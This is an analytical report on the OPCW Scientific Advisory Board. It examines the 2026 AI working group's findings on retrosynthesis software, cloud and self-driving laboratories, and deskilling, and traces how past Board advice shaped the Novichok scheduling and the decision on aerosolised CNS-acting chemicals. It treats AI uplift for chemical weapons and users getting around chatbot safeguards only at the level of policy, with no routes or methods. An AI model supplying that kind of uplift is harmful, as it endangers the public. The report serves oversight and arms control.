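OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twelve weeks before the date on the report. The last Board session that fed into the report took place in September 2022, so the members could be excused for missing it. They had less excuse for leaving out language models altogether, because OpenAI had made GPT-3, an earlier model that could write fluent answers on a wide range of subjects, available to outside developers in 2020. Few people outside the field expected such models to become useful in chemistry so soon, but the Board was still late, because part of its job is to spot such developments before they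 are obvious.

The omission left a gap in how the Board thought about risk. Its worries about AI in 2023 were mostly that it would speed up the search for toxic molecules and for routes to make them, and that robots would take over laboratory work. These worries mainly concern people who already know some chemistry. A chatbot can explain a subject to a beginner, answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong, so it may let more people attempt difficult work.

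The Board worried about outsiders gaining expertise, but it didn't raise this concern in its pages on AI. It warned that non-state groups could get academic and design help for 3D printing through online platforms, and it made a similar point about amateur biologists. If it had also asked whether AI could help outsiders gain expertise, it might have thought of chatbots even without knowing about ChatGPT.

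### Noticing a technology, judging its risk and predicting its timing

Noticing new technologies is the easiest part of the Board's job, and the part it does best. With so many briefings and workshops, it is unlikely to miss a technology that is already widely researched. The clearest exception is language models, which came from outside chemistry. The Board had warned in 2018 that important developments "may not be easily recognised" if it looked only in chemical forums.

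Estimating how much a technology adds to the risk of chemical weapons is harder, and the Board's record is uneven. In 2012 it rated the risk from nanotechnology as low. In the 2018 OPCW report it gave several more possibilities the same rating and usually explained why, often by asking whether there was an easier way to do the same thing. The Board complained that many publications covered what was theoretically possible and few covered what was "realistically achievable", given the constraints of real industry.

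The 2023 report rates risks less often. It sets out the benefits and possible misuses of AI, 3D printing and biotechnology but doesn't rate their risk as low, medium or high. Perhaps members found it easier to agree that something needed watching than on how dangerous it was. A rating of "low" can turn out to be wrong, but governments can dispute it and the next Board can check it. The OPCW can't tell from a list of possible misuses whether to worry more about AI-designed poisons or about drones spraying an ordinary industrial chemical.

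The Board hardly tries to predict timing. The most precise dates in its 2018 report were for other people's projects, such as an effort to synthesise a complete yeast genome by 2020. The Board acknowledged that prediction is difficult, noting that between the 2013 and 2018 conferences some technologies had fallen short of expectations, while gene editing, AI and drones had advanced significantly after decades in simpler forms.

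It also advised members to talk to the people developing new technologies and to follow patents and private investment, because searching the literature was not enough. It suggested crowd-sourced forecasts and discussed the Delphi method, in which experts make predictions, see a summary of each other's answers and revise their own. It recommended that the Secretariat strengthen its ability to forecast as well as to monitor.

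Little of this appears in the 2023 report, which gives no date or probability for any misuse of AI. Its forecast for the field is that "further major progress is expected". That is general enough that it is unlikely to be wrong, but it doesn't help the Secretariat decide when to act.

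## What did the OPCW's working group on AI conclude in 2026?

The group concluded that AI and automated laboratories could reduce the skill needed to design and make toxic chemicals. It also expected signs of misuse to appear more often in people's online activity and less often in the chemicals and equipment they buy. Its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations, half of them about how the OPCW could use AI in its own work. The group did not test any AI model for dangerous capabilities, and the evidence it gives for its main warning is thin.

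### How the group worked

The Director-General announced the group in July 2024 for a one-year mandate in 2025. In between, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. One theme of the conference was that every region should benefit from AI (OPCW, 2025), and the group later returned to this in its recommendations.

The group's 15 members, three from the Board and 12 outside experts, came from 14 states. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired it, with Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco as vice-chair. Most members worked on chemistry, chemical data or defence. Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind was the only member from a company that develops the most advanced general-purpose models. Another Google DeepMind employee spoke to the group, but no invited speaker came from OpenAI, Anthropic or the UK's AI Security Institute, which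 tests models for the British government.

The group held fortnightly video calls and met in the Netherlands in April and September and in Shanghai in June. It heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from its own members and three from OPCW staff. Four subgroups covered synthesis and automation; data; prediction and sensors; and training. The whole group then agreed on the findings by consensus. The final report records no disagreements, though members and speakers had given quite different views of what AI could do.

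The terms of reference named six technical areas and asked the same three questions about each:

- What can people do now that they could not do before, and what opportunities and risks does that create?
- What limits further progress, and which obstacles are likely to remain?
- Which non-technical factors could speed up or slow down progress and adoption?

These are good questions because the second and third make it harder to list only impressive new abilities. The group also had six questions about the Convention, including which red flags might reveal misuse and which AI applications were ready for the OPCW to use. At least for chemical synthesis, its answers covered new capabilities much more fully than limits.

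### Planning how to make a molecule

The group found that retrosynthesis software could make a synthesis easier to plan by helping people choose a route, ingredients and reaction conditions. Some vendors do little or nothing to check who their users are, and some tools are open-source, so people can run them on their own computers.

At the group's April meeting, the subgroup on synthesis called this kind of planning "largely a solved problem", according to OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). By June it was more cautious. OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) reports that the subgroup reviewed several publicly available tools and found that they usually led users to routes already in the scientific literature. Finding new routes to complicated molecules took more sophisticated software, and judging whether a new route was feasible still took "deep human expertise".

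Two speakers in June helped explain the difficulty. Ning Xia, of the software company Chemical.AI, told the group that planning software could perform well on routes of up to ten steps but did poorly on longer ones. Bartosz Grzybowski, a chemist who works in Poland and South Korea, said there are more than 100,000 types of reaction, and whether a reaction works depends on the molecules involved. Published papers mostly report reactions that succeeded, so software trained on them learns little about failure. Grzybowski's team had combined AI with physics-based calculations to plan routes to several drugs that are difficult to make. Chemists confirmed those routes in the laboratory, and he still considered such checks essential.

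One speaker at the meeting showed that commercial software could propose several routes to known chemical weapons in less than a minute. The speaker did not show whether the routes would work or whether a beginner could follow them.

Whether planning is "solved" therefore depends on the user. A beginner might benefit from software that finds and organises a published route, but would still have to carry it out. A government with skilled chemists can already find published routes and would gain more from new ones, especially if they avoided ingredients that other governments watch. The final report's chapter on synthesis does not make this distinction, and it leaves out the subgroup's finding that people need expertise to judge new routes.

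### Cloud laboratories and self-driving laboratories

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for remote customers, who send instructions through a website and receive the data. Robots and staff at the provider's site handle the materials. Biotechnology and drug companies use these services to run many experiments or to use equipment they don't own. The OPCW report cites a 2025 study by Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories.

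A self-driving laboratory also chooses which experiment to do next. Its software analyzes each result, changes the conditions and runs another experiment with little human help. Researchers can share these laboratories over the internet too, so one site can be both a cloud laboratory and a self-driving one. The group found that cloud laboratories were already commercial services, while automated laboratories in general were most common in advanced research settings. It expected cheaper, more modular equipment to spread them further.

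The final report discusses at length what these laboratories might make possible but says little about how often they fail. At a meeting in April, the synthesis subgroup did not yet consider remote laboratories a reliable way to make chemicals. Stanisław Jastrzębski, of the Polish company molecule.one, told the meeting that an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of reactions fail. He cited a paper from the drug company Merck that found a 35 per cent failure rate for one widely used type of reaction.

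The chance that a synthesis fails rises quickly with the number of steps. If each of five steps had a 35 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. An experienced chemist can look at what went wrong, change the conditions and try again. A beginner could not rely on automation until it replaced that skill.

Jastrzębski thought the main obstacle was the software that plans reactions, not the robots. His company sells planning software, so he had a commercial reason to stress this. But Matthew Gaunt, a University of Cambridge chemist and member of the group, was even more cautious. According to the OPCW, he argued that truly predictive chemical models were decades away because the published data were poor and researchers couldn't quickly repeat a century of chemistry.

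For self-driving laboratories, the group answered the third standard question, on non-technical factors, by briefly listing cost, intellectual property, and safety and security concerns. It noted that together these made the long-term path hard to predict. Gaunt had been more specific in April, telling the group that researchers struggle to share the data needed to build better models because journals have different rules for reporting reactions and laboratories use incompatible electronic notebooks.

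### Does automation replace hands-on skill?

The group's central argument concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that chemists acquire by doing the work. It helps them fix a failing reaction or run one on a larger scale. In the past, the need for this knowledge, along with ingredients, equipment and suppliers, made chemical weapons harder to produce. The group argued that software was taking over parts of the work, such as choosing synthesis routes and reaction conditions, and that automated laboratories could carry out experiments for people who had never done them by hand.

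If that is right, authorities may have to look for different warning signs. Someone planning to make a weapon in their own laboratory has to buy chemicals and equipment, which a supplier or customs officer may notice, but a cloud laboratory's customer can order an experiment without buying either. The group therefore expected the signs to appear increasingly in digital activity, such as people's searches and the jobs they submit to a laboratory.

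The OPCW report gives mostly indirect evidence for its claim that AI may "deskill" complex tasks. It relies on a 2025 paper about AI and synthetic biology by Cindy Groff-Vindman and colleagues, both for this claim and for its statement that advanced chemical capabilities may become more accessible to people with limited technical backgrounds. Biology and chemistry share some problems, but the group did not explain why a finding about engineered organisms should hold for hazardous chemical reactions.

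The other sources support narrower points. A review of AI in chemical manufacturing describes software taking over planning and optimisation. Richard Canty and colleagues (2025) suggest that shared self-driving laboratories could serve users with varied skills, and the group added that these might include people without much hands-on experience. The group also cited Urbina and colleagues' experiment with a drug-discovery model, but that experiment was about designing molecules, and experts ran it. The group reported no experiment comparing what beginners could make with and without these tools.

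Jason Hein, a chemist at the University of British Columbia and a member of the group, described the closest thing to such an experiment at the April meeting, but it is missing from the final report. He said his team had adapted older equipment into an automated reactor, which helped a first-year undergraduate complete a complex synthesis. The reactor gave the student feedback, for instance when they added an ingredient too quickly or the colour was wrong.

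This is better evidence than a general statement that automation might help, because a beginner did real laboratory work. But the evidence comes from one student using a machine that specialists had built, and the meeting summary includes no comparison with students who worked without it. Hein saw these systems as tools that extend what chemists can do, best suited to shared facilities, and did not expect them to replace chemists.

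The argument about warning signs is stronger because it follows from how cloud laboratories work. But the provider still has to buy the chemicals, and a customer who wants a product instead of data needs someone to deliver it. Both steps give the provider a chance to notice something wrong. In June, the synthesis subgroup had also identified the need for laboratory testing as a possible point for monitoring misuse, but the final report does not develop this idea.

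Digital monitoring has gaps as well. A vendor can see how customers use its website, but it has no record of what someone does with open-source software on their own computer, so the group sensibly described digital controls as an addition to existing monitoring. It also cited a review by Alexander Tobias and Adam Wahab (2025), which found that safety and security concerns about self-driving laboratories seemed manageable if people prepared for them and somebody remained accountable.

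The evidence shows that software can do some of a chemist's planning and that laboratories can run experiments for distant customers. Estimating uplift would require knowing how far someone without training could get in making a chemical weapon, which the evidence does not show.

### Predicting toxicity and identifying unknown chemicals

AI models can estimate how toxic a chemical is, or how easily it evaporates, using only its structure. These estimates could help the OPCW choose detectors and protective equipment for the newest entries in Schedule 1, which are poorly documented.

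The group cited a 2018 study by Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues in which software predicted the results of nine toxicity tests across 190,000 chemicals. Its average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic chemicals, was 87 per cent. The animal tests were 81 per cent reproducible. The software's accuracy is impressive for routine screening, but an average over so many chemicals doesn't show how well it would do on a nerve agent unlike anything in its data.

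Laboratories often identify a chemical from its spectrum, the pattern an instrument records when, for example, the sample absorbs light or breaks into fragments. They compare the spectrum with a library of known spectra, which doesn't help if the chemical isn't in the library. AI can predict a chemical's spectrum from its structure, so the OPCW could build a library that includes chemicals nobody has yet made or measured.

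AI can also work in the other direction, proposing a structure from a spectrum. The OPCW report states that software can now do this "with high accuracy". But in April 2025, Anneli Kruve of Stockholm University, another member of the group, told her colleagues that identifying unknown chemicals this way still had low accuracy. The only model the final report names in this passage dates from 2021. The group may have seen better results after April, but it did not cite any there or explain the difference.

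Kruve's caution matters because a wrong identification could send investigators after the wrong chemical, or lead one government to accuse another unfairly. The group did recommend that the OPCW work with designated laboratories to check new models against reference standards. It also expected the four projects selected through the OPCW AI Research Challenge to provide information on predicting the properties and spectra of chemicals and on using AI in chemical forensics.

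### Monitoring AI and talking to its developers

In the first two of its 16 recommendations, the group asked the OPCW to keep following AI in general, and to build enough expertise to assess automated laboratories by meeting their developers, commissioning regular technical assessments and running exercises. It argued that one year of study could not be enough for a technology that changed so quickly.

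That is a good argument for a permanent arrangement, but the group did not propose one. At the April and June meetings, the subgroup on prediction had suggested a permanent AI unit within the Board. The final report instead offers periodic reviews by staff, meetings of experts, focus groups of Board members, or some combination of these. The OPCW could follow this advice by holding an occasional meeting, which might not be enough to keep up with AI.

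The next four recommendations cover outreach. One is to strengthen the OPCW's ties with other international bodies and with groups working on AI safety. Another is to form partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and journals. The aim is partly to tell developers about the Convention, since an engineer who builds chemistry software may know nothing about it.

Information flowing the other way would be just as useful. In April, Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind described how the company studied possible threats, tested its models against them and added safeguards. She invited members to take part in this wider safety work. But the final report does not recommend that the OPCW help design those tests, review them or ask developers for the results.

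The group also wanted the OPCW to keep a list of vendors that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The list could record how people access each tool and what safeguards its vendor has. OPCW staff could then encourage vendors of the tools they found most worrying to check customers' identities, screen requests for prohibited chemicals or test new models for dangerous abilities before release.

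This is one of the group's more practical proposals because it gives someone at the OPCW a specific task and requires no new legal powers to start. But the OPCW can only persuade vendors, and open-source tools may have no vendor that controls who uses them. A list of tools without checks could also help people who want to misuse them. The group said that listing a tool would not mean endorsing it, but did not say whether the list would be public.

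The group's fourth outreach recommendation is that the OPCW share a list of indicators of AI misuse with national authorities. The draft list covers, in broad terms, work on highly toxic chemicals with no evident legitimate purpose, unusual patterns of queries, attempts to hide who is making sensitive requests, and rapid work on new ingredients without a clear reason. It also covers accidental misuse by people who don't understand the risks.

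But many legitimate users would also match these descriptions. Toxicologists, pesticide researchers and the OPCW's own designated laboratories all have reasons to ask about dangerous chemicals. Suppose a service had 100,000 users, one of them malicious, and an indicator wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. Staff would have to check about 1,000 innocent people and might still miss the malicious user.

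The group did not report testing its indicators on real or simulated cases. It proposed regular updates to the list as technology changed, and workshops with experts from member states to develop it further. Those workshops should include vendors and cloud laboratories, because they have the records and know what ordinary use looks like. They could also identify which indicators would produce more false alarms than their staff could handle.

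### Using AI inside the OPCW

Three recommendations concern verification, and the most detailed is about the declarations that member states send to the OPCW. A declaration can run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. About 90 states submit declarations, in any of six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Staff have to enter the data from non-standard declarations by hand, which takes time and causes mistakes.

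The group recommended an AI system to turn declarations into searchable text, translate them and extract the important data. Experts would check the results, and the system would keep each government's original submission unchanged. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses AI to help with similar documents, running it on computers not connected to outside networks. The group suggested that the OPCW begin with a small pilot.

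Such a system could spot cases where one country's declared exports of a chemical don't match another's declared imports. It would help less with information that governments never send. Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, told the April meeting that almost a third of member states had yet to pass the laws they need to enforce the Convention, and that this had led to significant underreporting. Browne added that classified data, and disagreement among governments over what counts as a risk, limited the use of AI in verification.

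In its other two verification recommendations, the group asked the OPCW to look for further uses of AI, such as finding anomalies in declarations or studying satellite images, and to evaluate AI models for detecting chemicals. The group wanted people to make all final decisions. It also warned that attackers might try to deceive AI-based detectors, so the OPCW would have to protect the models and their data as well as check their accuracy.

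The working group made five recommendations on organisational readiness and training. It said the OPCW should hire data scientists and software engineers, set up a secure chatbot for its staff, train inspectors with virtual reality, and use AI to simulate chemical plants and accidents. Virtual reality lets inspectors practise dangerous situations repeatedly, but it doesn't reproduce the heat and weight of protective clothing, so the group wanted training with real chemical agents to continue.

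The fifth, mapping chemicals outside the schedules, concerns future threats more than training. The group wanted the OPCW to explore using AI to look for unscheduled chemicals that resemble known weapons. It also suggested looking for ways to make known agents from unscheduled ingredients, and predicting the properties that detectors and protective equipment would have to handle.

Such a map could give laboratories a head start and help governments decide what to add to the schedules, but a very long list of candidates might not be much use. In June, the synthesis subgroup had warned that AI generators tend to produce sets of structures so large and vague that it is extremely difficult to decide which ones matter. Synthesis-planning software can't help until someone has chosen a molecule to study.

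A good map would also be dangerous if misused, because it would show where the treaty's checks are weakest. The group set out general rules for protecting confidential data but none specific to this project. Before starting, the OPCW would need to decide who may see the results, how much to tell member states and whether to keep some findings out of any central file.

The last two recommendations aim to help member states. One is a training programme on using AI safely, managing data and recognising misuse. The other would pair countries with advanced AI skills with those still developing them, following an arrangement the OPCW already uses for laboratories. Both fit the concern at the Rabat conference that all regions should benefit.

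The recommendations would give OPCW staff a lot of work. The terms of reference called for both short-term and long-term actions, but the final list does not separate them or give deadlines, costs or an order of priority. If money is short, the OPCW could start with either the chatbot or the vendor list and reasonably say it was following the group's advice.

### What the group did not do

The group reviewed software and watched demonstrations, but it did not measure uplift or test whether an AI model would help someone make a chemical weapon. It also set no capability threshold at which a developer should add safeguards or hold back a release. Its terms of reference did not specifically ask for any of this, and a one-year group with three full meetings would have struggled to run a good study of uplift.

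The OPCW report can help AI evaluators decide which tools and laboratory services to examine, but because of these gaps, it can't help them decide whether a particular model is dangerous. At the April meeting, members asked whether current model evaluations were good enough to identify changing threats, and discussed how users get around chatbots' safeguards. The final report does not answer that question or assess chatbots' safeguards.

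The group also wrote that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of ...", but argued that it could take part in discussions about AI rules and contribute to certification standards meant to prevent misuse in chemistry. The general purpose criterion still bans a chemical weapon designed with AI, but it doesn't give the OPCW authority over the company that made the model.

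Hotchkiss and Mousannif described the report's analysis as "policy-neutral" in their briefing slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, and left political considerations to the Director-General and member states. This division of labour is reasonable, but advice to hire staff, contact companies and train governments still involves policy choices.

The final report gives surprisingly little attention to the dangers of language models. It mentions that people could use them to undermine the Convention, but discusses them mainly as tools for translating, summarising and finding information. Its glossary defines a large language model as a program that uses "knowledge bases and inference rules" to imitate human experts. That describes an expert system, an older kind of AI, whereas a language model learns patterns from large amounts of text.

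The group used AI to help write the glossary, partly to ensure its accuracy. It also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to combine members' contributions into draft text. Experts were supposed to review everything. The mistake doesn't undermine the report's chemistry, but it is awkward in a report that tells OPCW staff to check AI's work.

### What has already dated

The group finished its year of study in December 2025, and its treatment of language models is now the most outdated part of its work. Much stronger models have since replaced the one the group used to help with drafting. By late 2026, AI agents could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and general-purpose language models could control robots. The group had foreseen agents that pursue a goal over long periods, but discussed them in only one paragraph.

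Gaunt's estimate that predictive chemistry was decades away also deserves less weight than it did in April 2025, because AI research has moved much faster than many experts expected. His reasons hold up better. Stronger reasoning may help a model plan experiments and learn more from their results, but someone still has to run those experiments, and poor data from old ones don't improve by themselves.

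The group's warning about specialist chemistry software may now be too narrow for the same reason. Someone who once needed separate programs to search the literature, plan a synthesis route and write instructions for a robot may now be able to have one general-purpose agent use them all. A list of only chemistry software vendors would omit the company that supplies the agent.

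## How does the Board's advice become policy?

The Board can only recommend, so its advice, including the 16 recommendations of its working group on AI, has no effect until OPCW staff or member states act on it. Staff can carry out some advice themselves, but the rest needs governments to agree, and governments rarely adopt the Board's advice outright in a formal decision. *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* gives two examples of such decisions from the Board's first 25 years. One decision set concentration limits below which members need not declare certain Schedule 2 chemicals, and the other created an advisory board on education.

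### From the Board to the Conference

Tang and Curty described the first part of this process in *Briefing to States Parties* (2019), when they were the Board's chair and vice-chair. The Board reports to the Director-General, who sends the report and a written response to the Executive Council. The Council therefore sees the Board's own words, but the Director-General decides what staff will do about them.

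The Council usually just notes the response, as it did in July 2025. OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Sixth Session of the Executive Council* (2021) records the same outcome four years earlier. For the Council to do more, at least one government has to draft a decision and persuade others to support it.

Under the two-thirds rule, a decision of substance in the Council needs 28 votes however many members abstain, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. In the Conference, as The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* explains, the two-thirds majority counts only the members that vote yes or no. A government that dislikes a proposal but doesn't want to oppose it openly can therefore help block it by abstaining in the Council, but not in the Conference.

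No single government can veto a decision in either body, though some think one should be able to. Quinn (2021) reported in *OPCW*, a summary of that year's Conference, that several countries abstained from votes because there was no consensus. Pakistan's ambassador told the meeting that decisions without consensus would produce only "politicization and hollow grandstanding". Forcing a vote can also make later cooperation harder. In June 2018, members voted to let the OPCW identify who was behind chemical attacks, and CBW Events, which publishes daily reports on these meetings, wrote that this "came at a political cost". A sponsor that could win a vote may still prefer to weaken its proposal or wait.

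Advice about industrial inspections often goes through another stage. According to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019), the Secretariat takes it to informal consultations called the industry cluster and seeks consensus there. Governments can hold up a recommendation at this stage without voting against it.

### What the Secretariat can do alone

The Director-General runs the staff, so advice about how they work can take effect quickly. In June 2019, for example, the Board recommended training staff in forensic methods and improving the forensic instructions for collecting and storing samples. Neither needed a decision by governments if the existing budget could cover the cost.

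The Secretariat can also explain the rules to members. In January 2020 it issued *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections*, which explained what members had to do about chemicals that the Conference had just added to Schedule 1. But staff can't create such duties themselves, and they need the Council's approval even to add data to the OPCW's database for identifying chemicals.

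OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), Arias's reply to the Board's 2023 report, reflects this limit. He made changes in chemical production a priority for the Secretariat to monitor. The Board wanted members to share data on the newest Schedule 1 chemicals, but he could only "urge" them to do so.

Among the AI working group's recommendations, hiring data scientists would be harder than starting the vendor list, because the Conference controls the budget.

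Individual governments can also act on the Board's advice without waiting for others. The United Kingdom updated its guidance on declaring scheduled chemicals after the Board advised on the subject in 2016, as *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* notes.

### How the schedules change

Amending the main text of the Convention is very difficult. It takes a special conference at which a majority of all members vote in favour and none votes against, and every member that voted in favour must then ratify the change. The negotiators expected that technical details would need updating more often, so Article XV has an easier procedure for them, which also covers the schedules:

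1. A member state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who passes it to all the others.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the Convention.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Council recommends that members adopt or reject it.
4. If no member objects within another 90 days, the Council's recommendation stands.
5. If any member objects, the Conference decides at its next session, by two-thirds if it can't reach consensus.

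A change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval. One objection can delay a change by months but can't stop one that most governments want.

Only member states can begin this procedure, probably because it can impose duties on them and their companies. Listing a chemical brings declarations and inspections, and listing it in Schedule 1 also strictly limits its production and trade. Governments may not want a group of scientists, or the head of an international organisation, to start that process.

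The drawback is that a chemical can worry scientists for years without any government proposing to list it. Governments may also have reasons to avoid the subject, such as not wanting to reveal what they know about a secret weapon.

### The nerve agents that members listed in 2019

In April 2011 the Board discussed reports of new types of nerve agents, including some that the schedules didn't cover. No government proposed adding them. On 4 March 2018, someone used one of these agents in the English city of Salisbury, poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June killed one person. Britain accused Russia of the attack, and Russia denied it.

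On 30 April, eight weeks after the attack, then Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü asked the Board for advice. OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018) contains the full text of his request, which set nine tasks. These included searching papers and patents for related chemicals, summarising what was known about detection and treatment, checking whether the schedules covered the chemicals, and identifying gaps in knowledge. Üzümcü wanted "a clear, factual basis" for governments' discussions, and did not ask the Board whether governments should change the schedules.

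Twelve Board members volunteered for the work, and the Board had its answer ready on 3 July, nine weeks after the request. This was fast for people with other jobs, and it let governments hear the findings before the Council met later that month.

In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents to Schedule 1. Russia responded with its own proposals six weeks later. The dates below come from the two decisions that followed, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

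| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's examination | Recommended adoption on 14 January 2019 | Met on 25 February 2019 |
| Objection by a member within 90 days | Yes | Yes |
| Revised text | None | 24 September 2019 |
| Adoption by the Conference | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |

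The objection delayed the joint proposal by roughly seven months, since it would otherwise have been approved in about mid-April 2019. In the meantime, the four governments held consultations with the Secretariat's help, and Russia submitted a modified text. The Conference, which had never changed the schedules before, then adopted both proposals by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019).

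This outcome depended on scientific work done mostly outside the Board. Laboratory analysis for the OPCW's missions to Britain confirmed which chemical the attacker had used and that it was unscheduled. The Conference cited those results and the Director-General's evaluation in its decision on the joint proposal. It did not mention the Board in either decision.

The Salisbury attack explains the timing much better. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* quoted the Dutch foreign minister, Stef Blok, who called the listing a "strong response to the #Salisbury chemical attack". The OPCW's press release, which China Daily quoted, also linked the changes to the "recent use" of chemical weapons.

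Agreement was also easier because the Secretariat believed that none of the chemicals had industrial or commercial uses, so companies had little reason to resist. Russia's proposals helped too, by giving it something to gain from a process that had begun with an accusation against it. Governments that didn't want to take sides could support both texts.

Governments would probably have made the decision without the Board. The Board's 2011 discussion had not led any government to act, although the evidence was also thinner then. In 2018, the Board gave governments a common set of facts, compiled by scientists from many countries. Those facts may have helped governments decide which related chemicals to include, and they were a better basis for debate than press speculation.

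### The 2021 decision on drugs that act on the brain

The Convention's exemption for law enforcement covers tear gas, but for years it was unclear whether police could also knock people out by spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as strong opioid painkillers. In October 2002, Russian security forces used such an aerosol to end a siege at a Moscow theatre, and more than a hundred hostages died.

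The Board considered these chemicals as part of its work on riot control agents, which it summarised in its April 2018 report to the Review Conference. The treaty defines a riot control agent as a chemical whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. The Board found that chemicals acting on the central nervous system don't meet this definition, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation.

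It also explained why they are dangerous as aerosols. A drug may be safe when a doctor controls the dose and watches the patient, but a cloud spreads unevenly, people respond differently, and police would want it to work quickly. The Board concluded that the safety margin could be "very low" and noted that using them this way had already caused deaths.

These findings did not settle the legal question, because riot control is only one kind of law enforcement. A chemical can fail the test for riot control agents and still arguably be lawful for some other police purpose. Governments still had to decide that spraying a chemical this likely to kill was unsuitable for law enforcement.

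Switzerland first raised the matter in a paper for the 2008 Review Conference, according to *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn Permanent Representative of the Swiss Confederation* (Walker-Nederkoorn, 2022). Australia became another leading advocate in 2014, and the United States later joined them in drafting a decision. The United States had a partly military motive. Its State Department, quoted in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, wanted to stop countries from developing an "offensive capability" under the guise of police work.

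The Council considered one version of the draft in October 2020 and a revised version in March 2021. Russia asked to postpone the decision until the next session, but the Council rejected the request by 27 votes to five, with nine abstentions. It then adopted the draft with 28 votes in favour, the minimum required, three against (China, Iran and Russia) and ten abstentions. All 27 members that had opposed the postponement voted for the draft, as did Senegal, which had abstained on the postponement.

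OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records that the Conference approved the decision on 1 December by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Abstentions did not count towards the total, so the decision passed with 89 per cent of the vote. If they had counted, it would have needed 86 votes and failed by one.

The Conference decided in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) that spraying these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision doesn't cover other permitted uses, such as medicine and research.

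Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision contradicted the Convention and didn't specify which chemicals it covered. According to TASS, he said there were about 10,000 such substances, used in farming, medicine and other fields. The decision doesn't restrict those ordinary uses, so that part of the objection is weak. His objection to the missing list is stronger. A police force with an unfamiliar chemical might claim that the chemical acts mainly on some other part of the body, and the Conference didn't say who would settle the dispute.

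It is also unclear how much the decision binds anyone. Switzerland told the Conference that the decision created no new legal obligations, and Quinn quotes South Korea's delegate making the same point. The sponsors saw it as a statement of what the treaty already meant. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* observes that the ten countries that voted against it might not feel constrained, and that they included Russia, which had used such an aerosol.

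The Board mattered more here than it did to the schedule changes. The Conference quoted the Board's reasoning in the decision, and Walker-Nederkoorn described the Board's work as "of particular importance". No new attack forced governments to act. The sponsors needed a reason to treat these drugs differently from tear gas, and a reason from an independent board was harder to dismiss as American or Swiss policy.

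Even so, the idea came from Switzerland, which began its campaign about a decade before the Board's 2018 report. The campaign would probably have continued without the Board, but the decision might well have failed. Nothing in the voting records shows that the Board changed any government's mind. But the decision passed the Council with no votes to spare, so the Board would have made the difference if it had persuaded even one government.

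The Conference also asked the Board to keep studying these chemicals and to report on them at least at every Review Conference, because the Conference's understanding rested on "the current state of scientific and technological progress". Governments can therefore reconsider if the facts change. Regular reports also make it harder for them to forget the subject, as they could after the Board discussed nerve agents in 2011.

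### The education board

From November 2012 to September 2014, the Board's temporary working group on education and outreach studied how to make scientists, students and others more aware of the Convention. It published its final report on 25 November 2014. About a year later, the Conference created a permanent Advisory Board on Education and Outreach.

This is the clearest case of governments doing what the Board recommended, and the one that depended least on natural science. The members of the working group knew how chemists learn and where their training left out the Convention, but their view that the OPCW needed another board was a judgement about how to organise the work, which no laboratory result could confirm.

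Governments had little reason to object to the education proposal, so it did not need an attack to make it urgent. It imposed no new inspections on their companies and took nothing from their armies or police. Education also appeals to countries that want more from the treaty than inspections.

Without the Board, the OPCW would probably still have done some education work, since it needs to explain the treaty to the people who handle chemicals. But a permanent advisory body would have been much less likely to appear when it did. The working group proposed a specific institution for governments to approve, which is easier to act on than a general call for more education.

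The new board has kept the subject on governments' agenda. At the 2021 Conference, members considered and noted a report on the board's activities over the previous year. In October 2025, the OPCW Executive Council's agenda had separate items for education and outreach and for emerging technologies. Because the subject comes up regularly, somebody has the task of asking each year whether chemists know more about the Convention, though this doesn't prove that they do.

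The case is also a useful precedent for AI. A working group with a fixed deadline found that its subject needed permanent attention, and the Conference set up a permanent body for it. The AI working group did not propose such a body in 2026, so governments had no similar proposal to vote on.

### What helped these proposals succeed

In the two cases about weapons, the Board answered a narrower question than the one governments had to decide. It described the new nerve agents without saying whether to list them, and it compared drugs with the definition of a riot control agent without ruling on what police may do. Governments that disagreed about policy could still use its answers. If the Board had told governments how to vote, they would probably have given more attention to its members' nationalities than to their evidence.

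The Conference also had the power to adopt the final text of each proposal. Nobody had to negotiate a new treaty, and the general purpose criterion already banned the new nerve agents as weapons. The schedule changes created work for national authorities, but the duties were familiar and applied to chemicals that industry didn't use. Advice that would make thousands of ordinary factories change their declarations faces much more resistance.

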